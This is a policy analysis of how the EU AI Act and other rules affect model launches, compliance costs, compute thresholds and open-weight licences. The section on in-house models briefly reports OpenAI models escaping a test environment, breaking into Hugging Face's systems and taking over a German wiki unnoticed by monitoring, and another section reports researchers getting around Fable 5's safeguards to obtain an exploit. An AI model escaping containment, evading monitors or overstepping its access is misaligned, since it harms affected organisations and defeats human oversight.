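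The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's sudden ChatGPT ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries on GitHub, where developers store and share code. In their first paper, in 2023, the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians looked for tools that get around internet blocks. In a later version with over 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less routine work done. The ban lasted four weeks and was easy to evade, so these results give little idea of what a country loses when a company withholds a model for a year.

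In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would release a Llama model that handles images as well as text, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". No regulator had ordered this. The dispute was about training data. A month earlier, at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises the company for the whole EU, Meta had paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still planned to release the model in the UK, and it continued to release its text-only Llama models in the EU. Both decisions fit GovAI's pattern.

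Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports that Meta repeated the decision in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta excluded Europe through a licence clause rather than a technical barrier.

The earlier calculation helps explain why Meta holds back more releases than its rivals. Meta gives the Llama models away, so European downloads bring it almost no direct revenue, and V is close to zero. But it has a huge advertising business in Europe, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A company in that position won't release a model in Europe unless compliance costs almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so they lose customers every month they stay out of Europe.

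### Other late products and the reasons companies gave

Companies have blamed several laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms and is not specific to AI. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, reached the EU only in spring 2025, and Apple attributed the delay to uncertainty about that law.

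The AI Act is a doubtful explanation for a delay in 2024, because none of its duties applied until February 2025, though OpenAI may have been preparing for them. Companies were already citing the Act before then, which is one reason to treat their statements with care.

Jackson lists other delays. Meta's AI assistant for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived in the EU 18 months after its American launch. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, came nine months late and at first only to eight member states. OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK weeks after its general launch, according to Fortune (2025).

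Sébastien Pant, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued that people miss nothing through these delays when a company cannot guarantee that its product respects the law. Regulators can change a product without removing it. After the Irish data protection authority took X to court, the company agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok.

Counting delayed launches is a poor way to measure the effects of AI rules, because it treats a late launch as a negative effect even if the company spent the time making the product safer, and it misses the effect when a company changes its training data and launches on schedule.

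### Meta's Muse agent

The clearest case since enforcement began in August 2026 is Muse, another Meta product to reach Europe late. Muse is a personal AI agent that can book travel, shop and send emails through a user's accounts. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December, 90 days later. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK got the agent about two weeks before the EU.

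Meta does not appear to have given a public reason for the gap. Data protection seems the most likely one, since an agent that reads a person's email and calendar handles far more personal data than a chatbot does. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, noted continuing concerns about the agent's access to user data. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), European users can choose what Muse can read in a connected account, and a different setting determines whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models.

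Those controls would address concerns that a data protection authority is likely to raise, but they do not prove that the law caused the delay. Meta also had to translate the product and sign up local shopping and travel partners, some of whom were still to join in December. Companies often launch at home first for such reasons. The timing does not suggest that the AI Act caused the delay either, because its duties on model providers had applied since August 2025.

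Muse is free for most tasks, so the delay probably cost Meta little revenue. Meta mainly lost three months when it could have signed up users before a rival did.

### When the developer's own government shuts off a model

A government can also use its power over a domestic developer to decide who may use that developer's models abroad. The United States did this on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models.

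Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

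Law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad, and under American law, showing the technology to a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested other models and found that many, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order did not keep the capability from anyone,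 because an American export control on Fable 5 does not apply to a Chinese model.

Access came back in stages:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
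| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved on 26 June. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners.

In return, Anthropic added a filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report serious misuse quickly and set aside computing power for government testing. These promises are similar to the AI Act's duties on evaluation and incident reporting, which took the EU several years to write into law and begin enforcing.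 Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the method used and wants a transparent process based in statute.

A Californian company can avoid EU rules by giving up its European customers, but Anthropic could not avoid the order by leaving the United States, where it has its offices, staff and bank accounts. A penalty for ignoring the order was almost certain and could have ended the business, so Anthropic complied within hours. The EU usually gives AI companies much more time to comply.

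The two kinds of rule also shut out different people. A website can guess a visitor's country from their IP address, as American newspapers did when they blocked visitors from Europe in 2018. Nationality is much harder to check online, so an order barring foreigners from the model also cut off Americans.

Europeans lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, far less than the 71 days they waited for the Claude 3 Opus web app. However, they had no say in the decision and no way to prepare. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

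In early 2026, the models that most Europeans could not use were those that companies offered only to selected organisations, such as Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber. GovAI did not find that European law had caused these restrictions. The companies feared that hackers would misuse the models, and most Americans could not use them either. But European governments have little influence over which organisations get access. In May, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would secure access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers began, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

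### Models that never leave the company

A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Most leading models are used this way for some time. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. A company may keep a model in-house permanently, and the strongest ones are useful there for writing code, running experiments and helping to build their successors.

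Recital 97 of the AI Act explains when a general-purpose AI model counts as on the EU market, and so when its provider's duties apply. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before release are also exempt. But if a company builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as on the market.

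The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, apply the same tests. For example, if a service that detects bank fraud runs on a model the provider never sells separately, the duties still apply because the model is essential to a service for others.

Lawyers disagree about how much internal use of AI models the EU AI Act covers. Pistillo (2025) sets out both sides in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He concludes that most internal use is probably covered, though he calls the question open.

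The main argument against covering in-house models rests on the Act's wording. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put AI *systems* into service, including for their own use, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. A company that uses its model in-house has arguably not placed it on the market. Pistillo replies that companies usually connect a model to their code, computers and other tools, which turns it into a system, and that recital 97 then treats the model as being on the market. He adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover the weaker, specialised AI that a company uses internally but not its most capable models.

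A laboratory that uses a model to help design its next one could also argue that this work falls under Article 2(6), which exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo doubts that it does, because general-purpose models rarely have a sole purpose and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Work on a company's next commercial model looks more like product-oriented research, and the exemption for that ends when the company puts the system into service.

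For an American laboratory, where a model is used may matter as much as what it is used for. The Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use *in the Union*. If engineers in San Francisco run a model on servers in Texas, it is hard to see how that counts as use in the Union. The case for coverage is stronger if staff in a Paris or Dublin office use the model, or if people in the Union use its output. It is unsettled whether such output includes code that an internal model writes for a product sold in Europe.

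Whether the EU AI Act covers models kept in-house became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts publicly shared models. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (The Next Web) explains that the evaluation and incident-reporting duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market, and that OpenAI had never released this one. Andrš still warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

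OpenAI's best defence is probably that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, and this model was still at that stage. The argument that it was only used internally is weaker, since the model ended up inside another company's computers. If the break-in affected the rights of people in the EU, recital 97's exception for internal processes would not apply, but the research exclusion still might. Nobody has brought the case to court.

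In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI's monitoring missed the takeover, which outside researchers discovered. OpenAI did file a serious-incident report with the Commission in this case. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether the argument about unreleased models would apply to those agents.

California's SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, so a Californian lab that holds a model back may avoid the EU's duties but must still meet California's. If the EU's courts side with Pistillo, companies that signed the Code of Practice would also have to evaluate their in-house models, including for the ability to automate AI research.

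## Whether provider obligations favour the largest AI labs

Most of the AI Act's requirements for model providers cost about the same regardless of the provider's size, which in principle favours large companies. But the cost looks too small to determine who can build the most capable models. It may matter more to a developer that has only just reached the Act's top tier, but nobody has measured the effect on such developers.

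### How far the GDPR evidence carries over

The GDPR applies to far more firms than the AI Act. The Act's basic duties cover the developers of a few hundred models, and its heaviest duties cover about a dozen companies.

Most of the apps that disappeared from the Play Store in 2018 had few users, so almost any compliance cost exceeded what the European market was worth to their developers. A company that can pay for 10^25 FLOP of training compute has investors, lawyers and usually European customers. The app study is therefore a poor guide to how OpenAI will respond, but a better guide to how a five-person team with a model just above 10^23 FLOP will.

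The vendor study is also an imperfect guide to AI. Websites dropped small vendors in 2018 partly because a site could be liable for what a vendor did with its visitors' data. A company that builds on a general-purpose model is not normally liable for its supplier's missing documents. It does have a strong reason to prefer a developer that accepts the EU's rules, because a company that brings in a model whose developer has excluded the EU takes on the provider's duties itself. Makers of hiring and credit software will have another reason from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start and they will need information from their model suppliers to comply. If AI customers ever turn to the largest suppliers, as websites did, it will probably be around then.

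### What compliance costs a model provider

The European Commission's 2021 cost estimate covered its original proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models. No provider seems to have published its compliance costs since the duties began. The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The memo estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which the nonprofit considered the most burdensome version then under negotiation.

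| Extra cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.8 million | €1.0 million | €1.4 million |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The estimate for internal evaluations is based on five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries: three operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year and two researchers at about €425,000. Each tenfold increase in compute adds a third to the time they need. The figure for external evaluations is a guess at what a mature market of auditors would charge. A hundredfold increase in compute raises the total cost by only about 70%, so it is nearly fixed.

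About €330,000 of the flat €360,000 is for a quality management system, which the final Act requires for high-risk products but not for general-purpose models, so that part of the estimate is too high. The memo also leaves out the costs of a copyright policy, a summary of training data, incident reports, a representative in the EU, and protecting a model's weights against theft. Protecting the weights could cost a top-tier provider more than all the other obligations combined.

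Providers also have to deal with the regulator after launch. In August 2026, the AI Office sent them its first letters, titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found more complicated than the title suggested. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter duties, so a low figure helped its case.

### Compliance beside the training bill

The percentages in that table depend heavily on what counts as investment. For each model, The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips used to train it, plus a year of wages based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. It reasoned that a developer has to raise that money before it can start. But a company can train many models on the same chips, and comparing compliance costs with the cost of one training run gives higher percentages.

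The European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold in the tens of millions of euros. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates about $100 million for 10^26. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) puts whole training programmes for 2026 frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The table below takes "tens of millions" to mean 20 to 50 million, uses 500 million for a frontier programme, and treats dollars and euros as equal because the estimates are rough.

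| Developer | Training cost | Estimated compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10^23 FLOP | €0.2–0.5 million | €50,000 (assumed) | 10–25% |
| Just above 10^25 FLOP | €20–50 million | €1.0 million | 2–5% |
| Just above 10^26 FLOP | €100 million | €1.4 million | 1.4% |
| Frontier programme | €500 million | €1.4 million | 0.3% |

The first row is the least certain. Its training cost is a hundredth of the cost at 10^25, and its compliance cost is an assumed €50,000, made up of €30,000 for documentation (the top of the Commission's range for a high-risk system) and €20,000 for a copyright policy and a data summary. At this scale, salaries cost far more than computing. Paying a team of ten €100,000 each would cost €1 million, which would bring the compliance share down to 3% or 4%.

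If complying with the rules for a top-tier model actually cost 5 million euros, as in the earlier invented example, that would be 1% of the cost of the frontier programme but 10% to 25% of the cost of training a model just above 10^25 FLOP. The expense would hardly affect the frontier lab, but it might make a newcomer hesitate to release in Europe, particularly if it had no European sales yet.

Even the frontier row overstates the burden on the leading companies, because a training run is a small part of what they spend. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that presumably pays for experiments and serving customers. At the third-quarter rate, 1.4 million euros is about 20 minutes of spending. Ten models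 a year at that cost would add roughly 0.04% to annual spending.

### The €400,000 and the 17%

People who argue that the AI Act overburdens small developers often cite much higher costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which studies how firms might sidestep the Act, reports that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives 17% as a possible cost of "complying with the EU AI Act alone".

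Both figures are for finished AI systems, mostly high-risk ones such as software that sorts job applicants. The 17% comes from a 2021 estimate, made before the draft law had any rules for general-purpose models. Most of the €400,000 is probably the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission's 2021 study estimated at about €330,000.

Far more firms make high-risk products than train large models. When the European Commission proposed extending simpler paperwork from small firms to slightly larger ones, it expected to help another 8,250 companies. A €400,000 cost would be a serious obstacle for a start-up with a budget of a million euros, and the high-risk rules may well favour large software firms over small ones. But those duties have not started, and their effect on software firms doesn't show whether Mistral can compete with OpenAI.

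### Who signed the Code of Practice

If the duties frightened off small developers, one might expect mostly large companies to have signed the Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it. Sorting them by size takes some judgement, but most are small or mid-sized:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed in full, large | Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow |
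| Signed in full, smaller | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, WRITER |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Absent despite a model above 10^25 FLOP | Meta, NVIDIA, Aramco, Inflection and three Chinese developers |

The smaller signatories took on few obligations because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to top-tier models. A firm like Pleias in effect promised to fill in a documentation form and follow a copyright policy. Developers that gave up on Europe had no reason to sign, so the list of signatories does not show who was deterred.

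Mistral is the most informative signatory of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its two largest models in Epoch AI's data were trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just inside the top regulatory tier, where compliance costs should be largest relative to training costs. Mistral still signed every chapter, but it is a French company with a large European business, so not signing was never a realistic option.

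Cost does not seem to have been the obstacle for the companies that refused. Meta could easily afford to comply. xAI accepted the chapter that costs the most to follow and declined the two cheaper ones, on transparency and copyright, which is the opposite of what a company short of compliance staff would have done.

The number of signatories has fallen slightly from the first list in August 2025, which had about 26 companies (Kroet, 2025), possibly because a few early signatories had no general-purpose model of their own. The much larger number that sometimes appears in the press, such as the more than 180 organisations in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

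### How many models the thresholds catch

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from chip counts, training time or benchmark scores. The counts below come from different groups using different methods.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2 | 2 |
| Early 2025 | 30 | 11 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 |

The Future Society made the first count. The 30 models come from an Epoch AI update that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites, and the 11 developers come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The last row comes from Epoch AI's own list. Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might be above it.

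OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and Mistral made two, so companies that signed the whole Code account for 21. At the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and South Korea, Epoch AI found only two models, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

The lower tier covers many more models. At least 324 had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The AI Office's first proposal, in April 2025, would have covered even more because it set the threshold at 10^22. The final guidelines raised it tenfold three months later, which exempted the smallest developers, whose paperwork costs are highest relative to their training costs.

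Epoch AI expected the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to grow from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later and more than 200 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for the start of 2027 were 10 and 80 models. It concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a great many models.

### What a fixed line does as training gets cheaper

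If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while chips improve, it will gradually apply to smaller companies. Suppose a training run of that size costs 20 million euros today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year. After five years, the run costs about 3.4 million. Compliance, which is mostly salaries, still costs about a million, so it rises from 5% of the cost of the run to nearly 30%. The leading labs will meanwhile have moved on to much larger models. A duty designed for a few of the largest labs would then be a heavier burden, relative to training costs, on firms far behind them, unless the Commission used its power to raise the threshold.

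Better algorithms have the opposite effect by letting developers reach the same capability with less computing. *Sovereign by necessity* estimates that by 2026 a developer could match a 2023 model for less than ten million dollars, even if the original cost several times as much to train.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had set new records (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

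Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes how models can become more capable without getting better at predicting text, which they learn in the first and usually largest stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

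A compute threshold could favour the leading labs for reasons unrelated to compliance costs. The companies with the most researchers and the most computing for experiments tend to find the best training methods, so they can stay below the threshold while building a model that a less efficient rival could match only by crossing it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that his company trains more efficiently than its peers. If he is right, laws with a 10^26 FLOP threshold constrain Anthropic less than they constrain a competitor with equally capable models.

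Anthropic has not tried to keep this advantage. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, and McCandlish said the change would probably affect it more than most other companies. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. The recommendation covers only large developers, so it would do little to hold back a start-up, even if a cynic might see a leading lab asking for rules that its rivals would struggle to meet.

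### Whether developers stay under the line on purpose

No developer is known to have kept a model below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to escape a law. Several models were trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, including Meta's Llama 3 70B and Movie Gen and the Chinese model Yi Lightning, but all of them came out in 2024, before any provider had duties under the EU AI Act.

The incentive to shrink a training run to stay below the threshold mainly affects developers who would otherwise land just above it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by a tenth, lose almost nothing in quality, and save about a million euros in compliance as well as the cost of the computing. A developer planning 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its run by four-fifths to get the same compliance saving, and a million euros would not justify that.

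Economists usually look for threshold avoidance by checking whether an unusual number of cases fall just below the threshold. Current estimates of training compute are too rough for that. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model it puts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could easily have used 3.6 × 10^24 or 1.8 × 10^25. When Epoch AI tested the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

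A subtler way round a threshold is to train an existing model much further. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that only large organisations could afford this at the frontier, because fine-tuning a 10^26 FLOP model with more than 15% of its original compute would cost over $15 million. The one-third rule in the European guidelines deals with the same problem.

Regulators may not notice if providers do avoid the obligations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November 2026 by three organisations, including The Future Society, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The organisations complain that the heaviest duties depend on what providers report about themselves, including how much compute they used, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these reports.

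### The case for entrenchment

The rules could entrench the leading labs even if the paperwork stops no one outright. A challenger that reaches the top tier has to hire evaluators, write a safety framework and secure its model weights when it is shortest of cash and staff. The leaders did most of this years ago. The AI Office has said it will consider a first-time provider's situation when it sets deadlines, which helps with the timing but not the expense.

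Established companies may also influence how officials interpret the rules. The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. All 21 can take part, but Google can send a specialist to every meeting, while a twenty-person start-up probably cannot. Over several years, officials might increasingly interpret vague duties according to what the largest labs already do, which may be expensive for other companies to copy.

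A signature also reassures customers. This could help small signatories most, because customers such as banks already know Microsoft. Not signing hurts a small developer more than it hurts Meta.

### Why the leaders would probably lead anyway

The field was already concentrated when the Act was still a draft, mainly because of the cost of computing. In December 2023, The Future Society found only six private companies with models above 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's estimates, the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a developer that spent 100 million on a run this year would need 240 million next year to keep pace, and the extra 140 million is a hundred times the estimated cost of complying.

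Forecasts of training costs have sometimes been wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists GPT-4's training run at $41 million and quotes a 2024 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the next generations would cost around $1 billion and then $10 billion. Two years later, most of Anthropic's models were below 10^26 FLOP, a scale that costs nearer $100 million. Cheaper runs have not made it possible for small firms to compete at the frontier, though, because total spending on computing has kept rising. A company that wants to find the efficient methods for itself has to pay for thousands of experiments that never become a product.

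Researchers who can test models for dangerous abilities are also scarce. The Future Society put their salary at €425,000, the highest figure it could find in 2023, which came from an Anthropic advert. A European start-up that wants to evaluate its models properly would have to compete for these people even without the Act. But the Act increases demand for them, which may cost newcomers more than the paperwork does.

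The Act probably does more good than harm for most small AI companies, which build on other firms' models. Nearly all of them avoid the provider's duties, and they gain a right to documentation that a ten-person company could hardly have negotiated with Google on its own.

Comparable documents should make it easier for downstream firms to switch models, which would weaken any single provider's hold on them. This is still a prediction, since nobody has yet checked whether these firms read the documents or change suppliers because of them.

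The leading labs also face the most supervision. After the summer's incidents, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It did not ask small developers about break-ins, because their models had not carried out any. The open letter's signatories argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

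### The developers nobody can see

Even if The Future Society's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, compliance costs do not determine who can afford to train a frontier model. The evidence is much weaker on whether they deter firms just below the largest labs from training a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because Epoch AI's data does not include models that were never trained.

One useful measure would be the number of developers, in Europe and elsewhere, that train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations for the first time each year. Mistral was the only European company among the 12 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, and it crossed that threshold before the duties applied. With numbers this small, a single new entrant would look like a trend.

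The AI Office is better placed to find out whether the compute threshold changes providers' plans, because their notifications should give it far more accurate compute figures than outsiders can infer from benchmarks. If many notified models fall just above the threshold, it is probably not changing anyone's plans. A gap just above the threshold and a cluster of models just below would suggest that it is. The office would need compute figures for those smaller models too, which it can request as part of their technical documentation.

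## Whether the rules push capable models into open release beyond their reach

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, and some of these reportedly rival the larger American models. Many of these companies have little or no business in Europe, so the European Commission has few ways to make them follow the AI Act.

The Act demands less of open models and is hard to enforce abroad, so some critics expect it to encourage open release. But Chinese companies began publishing weights two years before the Act's duties on model providers applied, and most of their known reasons have nothing to do with Europe. When European law has visibly affected an open release, the developer has usually responded by excluding Europeans.

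### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act drops some duties for providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, but only below the top tier:

| Duty | Closed model below 10^25 FLOP | Open-source model below 10^25 FLOP | Any model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
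| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The copyright duties remain because people can learn a lot about how a model works from its published weights, but almost nothing about whose books or photographs it was trained on.

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it under the permissive MIT licence. It needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. If it uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for its next model, all the duties apply, even under the same licence.

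The Act does not formally define open source. According to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Act only describes a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, together with public weights and public information about the model's architecture and use. Developers do not have to share their training data or code, and few do, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI brief on Chinese open-weight developers.

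The Commission's guidelines make the licence condition stricter than it sounds. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may require credit to the developer and include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission.

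The model must also be free to qualify. A developer cannot charge for access, offer the model only to customers who buy support, or demand personal data in return. The developer can still sell a hosted version as long as the weights remain free.

### What happens when a developer excludes the EU

Some licences bar Europeans altogether. Under paragraph 56 of the Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties then pass to the company that brings the model into the EU.

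Suppose a small firm in Lyon builds a customer-service tool on a model whose licence excludes Europe. The firm would be breaking the licence. It would also have to summarise the content of training data it has never seen and write technical documentation for a model it did not design. It could not use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes a whole continent is not open. That is a heavy burden for a small company, and most companies will pick another model.

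The Lyon firm would have a much easier time with a developer that ignores the AI Act without excluding Europe. The developer would remain the provider, so a missing training summary would be the developer's breach, and the firm would have to meet only the duties for its own product. This advantage will shrink for makers of high-risk products when the rules for them start in December 2027.

The guidelines' one-third rule for companies that modify a model is hard to apply to open weights, because developers often don't disclose the original training compute. A company that cannot find or estimate that figure instead uses a third of the compute threshold for the model's tier, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one in the top tier.

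A firm that fine-tunes a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP is not a provider if it knows that the original took 3 × 10^24, because it has used less than 2% of the original compute. If nobody can estimate the original compute, the same work makes the firm a provider.

### The Llama and Hunyuan licences

Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, Meta has withheld the licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there. The restriction covers every Llama 4 model, since all of them are multimodal, but it does not apply to people who use products built on the models. An American company can therefore sell a product built on Llama 4 to customers in Spain, while a Spanish company is not licensed to download the model and build the same product.

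It is therefore doubtful whether Meta has excluded the EU in the sense of the guidelines. Meta refuses to license the model to Europeans but accepts them as users. If that is not a clear exclusion, Meta is still the provider when the American company's product reaches Spain. No regulator or court seems to have decided this question.

Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, has gone back and forth on where its models may be used. In May 2024 it released an image model under a worldwide licence, with extra terms for companies with more than 100 million monthly users. Tencent (2025) reprints that licence in the legal notices for a later model that generates 3D objects. In November 2024 Tencent released its language model Hunyuan-Large under new terms that excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. Those terms also forbade using the model's output in those places, which matters because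 the AI Act can apply to a system whose output is used in the EU.

Hy3, the successor to the Hunyuan language models, has far looser terms. Tencent offers it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no territorial limits, according to *Tencent rolls out Hy3 internationally for enterprise AI* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| Release | Terms for Europeans | Open-source licence under the guidelines? |
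|---|---|---|
| Tencent image model, May 2024 | Same as elsewhere | No, because of the user limit |
| Tencent Hunyuan-Large, November 2024 | No use of the model or its output | No |
| Meta Llama 4, April 2025 | No licence, but may use others' products | No |
| Tencent Hy3, 2026 | Same as elsewhere | Yes |

The AI Act was probably not the main reason for Tencent's exclusion clause. The UK has no comparable law, and South Korea's parliament did not pass its AI Basic Act until a month after Hunyuan-Large came out. The EU, the UK and South Korea all have strict data protection laws that regulators had already used against AI companies, so data protection is a likelier reason, as it was for most of the delayed launches that GovAI studied.

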